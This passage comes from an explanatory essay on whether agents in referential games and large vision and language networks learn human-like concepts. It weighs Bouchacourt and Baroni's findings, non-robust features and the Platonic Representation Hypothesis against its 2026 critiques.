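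Bouchacourt and Baroni could have directly separated independent convergence from joint agreement in their 2018 agents by comparing senders from different successful pairs. If those senders had similar representations, coordination within a pair could not explain the similarity. Bouchacourt and Baroni report no such comparison, and any similarity could still have come from the VGG encoder that all the pairs shared.

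### A defect or a legitimate solution?

Bouchacourt and Baroni see the missing concepts as a problem to fix, and they call for games that give agents stronger reasons to communicate as people do. This matters in practice because low-level codes can fail when conditions change, as the pneumonia classifier did in new hospitals. A household robot's word for "boiling" would be of little use if another robot could interpret it only after receiving exactly the same pixels.

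The opposing view is that the agents made no error. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a tail or ears are no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), a philosophical paper, likewise argues that features people cannot recognise do not come only from overfitting, because they help predict the labels of real data. If both agents always receive identical copies of a picture, a code for exact pixels is a very good solution.

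Bouchacourt and Baroni compare the agents' private code to a "conceptual pact", an idea from Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark's 1996 paper on word choice in conversation. The comparison explains how such a code can be good enough for its users, but it doesn't show that the code contains concepts. People make these pacts out of words and concepts they already have, and can usually explain the result to someone else. The agents started with meaningless symbols and learned only from the reward.

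The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because one judges a code by how well it works in the game and the other by what people want to do with it afterwards. Ilyas and colleagues accept part of each. They treat non-robust features as real information, but conclude that if a model relies on them, no explanation of its behaviour can be both faithful and meaningful to people. They think getting such explanations will require building human assumptions into training.

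### Would larger networks converge anyway?

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) are more optimistic. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, they propose that capable networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained separately and on different data, including pictures and text.

Their main measure is the overlap between nearest neighbours. For each of $n$ items, they find the $k$ most similar items according to network A and according to network B, and calculate

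$$s = \frac{1}{nk}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|N_A(i) \cap N_B(i)\right|,$$

where $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$ are the two sets of neighbours. Among 78 vision models, those that did well on more tasks were more alike. Huh and colleagues also compared vision models with language models on pictures and captions from Wikipedia, and found that better language models agreed more with vision models. The highest score was only 0.16 out of 1. With ten neighbours, that means sharing between one and two of them on average. They leave open whether this counts as strong or weak alignment.

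They also offer a mathematical argument for an idealised world, in which pictures and text are each a complete, one-to-one record of the same events. Certain contrastive learners then arrive at representations in which the similarity of two observations equals, up to a constant,

$$K(a,b) = \log \frac{P(a,b)}{P(a)\,P(b)},$$

which is high when $a$ and $b$ occur together more often than chance would predict. The events are the same in both records, so these similarities are too. Real captions leave out most of what a picture shows, and Huh and colleagues acknowledge that the argument does not strictly apply to them.

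Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that model size inflates some of the evidence that networks converge. On global measures, which compare all similarities at once, wide networks look somewhat alike even when they are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match between any two layers, which favours deep networks because they have more pairs to compare. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled which caption went with which picture, and counted only similarity beyond what the shuffled data produced. The correlation between a language model's ability and its alignment with vision fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one global measure, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbour overlap. They concluded that networks converge on which items are close to each other, but found little evidence of convergence on the overall arrangement.

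Koepke, Zverev and colleagues also questioned the neighbour evidence in *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026). In a collection of only 1,024 pictures, an item's ten nearest neighbours may share no more than its broad category. When they enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. That was still far above chance, but two vision models or two language models kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62. Overlap among the nearest 1% of items stayed stable. They concluded that vision and language models share coarse categories but organise the details differently.

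Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) reply to these critics in *From Plato to Aristotle*, arguing that the studies disagree because their tests differ in strictness. They show that the correction for choosing the best layers can remove the global trend. When they compared fixed layers instead, a positive trend remained, so they consider global convergence an open question. They also attribute the collapse in the 15-million-item test at least partly to its scale, because an item's ten nearest neighbours are much closer to it in a larger collection. That explains why the test becomes harder, but pairs of the same type did far better on the same test, so the finding that pictures and text share mainly coarse structure still looks sound.

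*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) distinguishes agreement about relations between items from agreement about distances. According to Shi and colleagues, it finds that networks converge on relations both locally and globally. Its global measure uses the shortest set of links that connects all the items, but Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links two networks shared joined an item to its nearest neighbour. The global measure therefore adds little to the local evidence.

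Even if networks converge on the same features independently, those features may not be human concepts. Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on their altered pictures, and the architectures that learned most from the pictures were also the most easily fooled by adversarial examples made for another network. They take this as a sign that separately trained networks learn similar non-robust features. Agreement between vision and language models is better evidence of human categories, because the language models learned from text that people wrote. But *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) objects that alignment alone doesn't determine what a representation is about. A feature that two networks share could stand for black dogs, for dark shapes on pale backgrounds, or for either.

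### From small games to larger systems

Huh and colleagues limit their hypothesis to systems that must do well at many tasks. Harder goals have fewer solutions, so each added task should leave less room for idiosyncratic representations. The researchers expect that shortcuts, including representations "detached from reality", may work better for a single narrow purpose. A game with two pictures is about as easy and narrow as a task can be, so the 2018 result is not evidence against their hypothesis, and convergence among large models would not show that the agents had learned concepts.

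Larger systems may still use shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues stress that larger datasets do not remove the opportunities for them, and the silhouette results suggest that large models in 2025 still differed in which cues they depended on. Referential games show that two networks can succeed and agree closely without organising their inputs the way people do. The games can't show how common this is in larger systems. Researchers would have to test that directly, for example by removing or swapping the cues those systems might be using.
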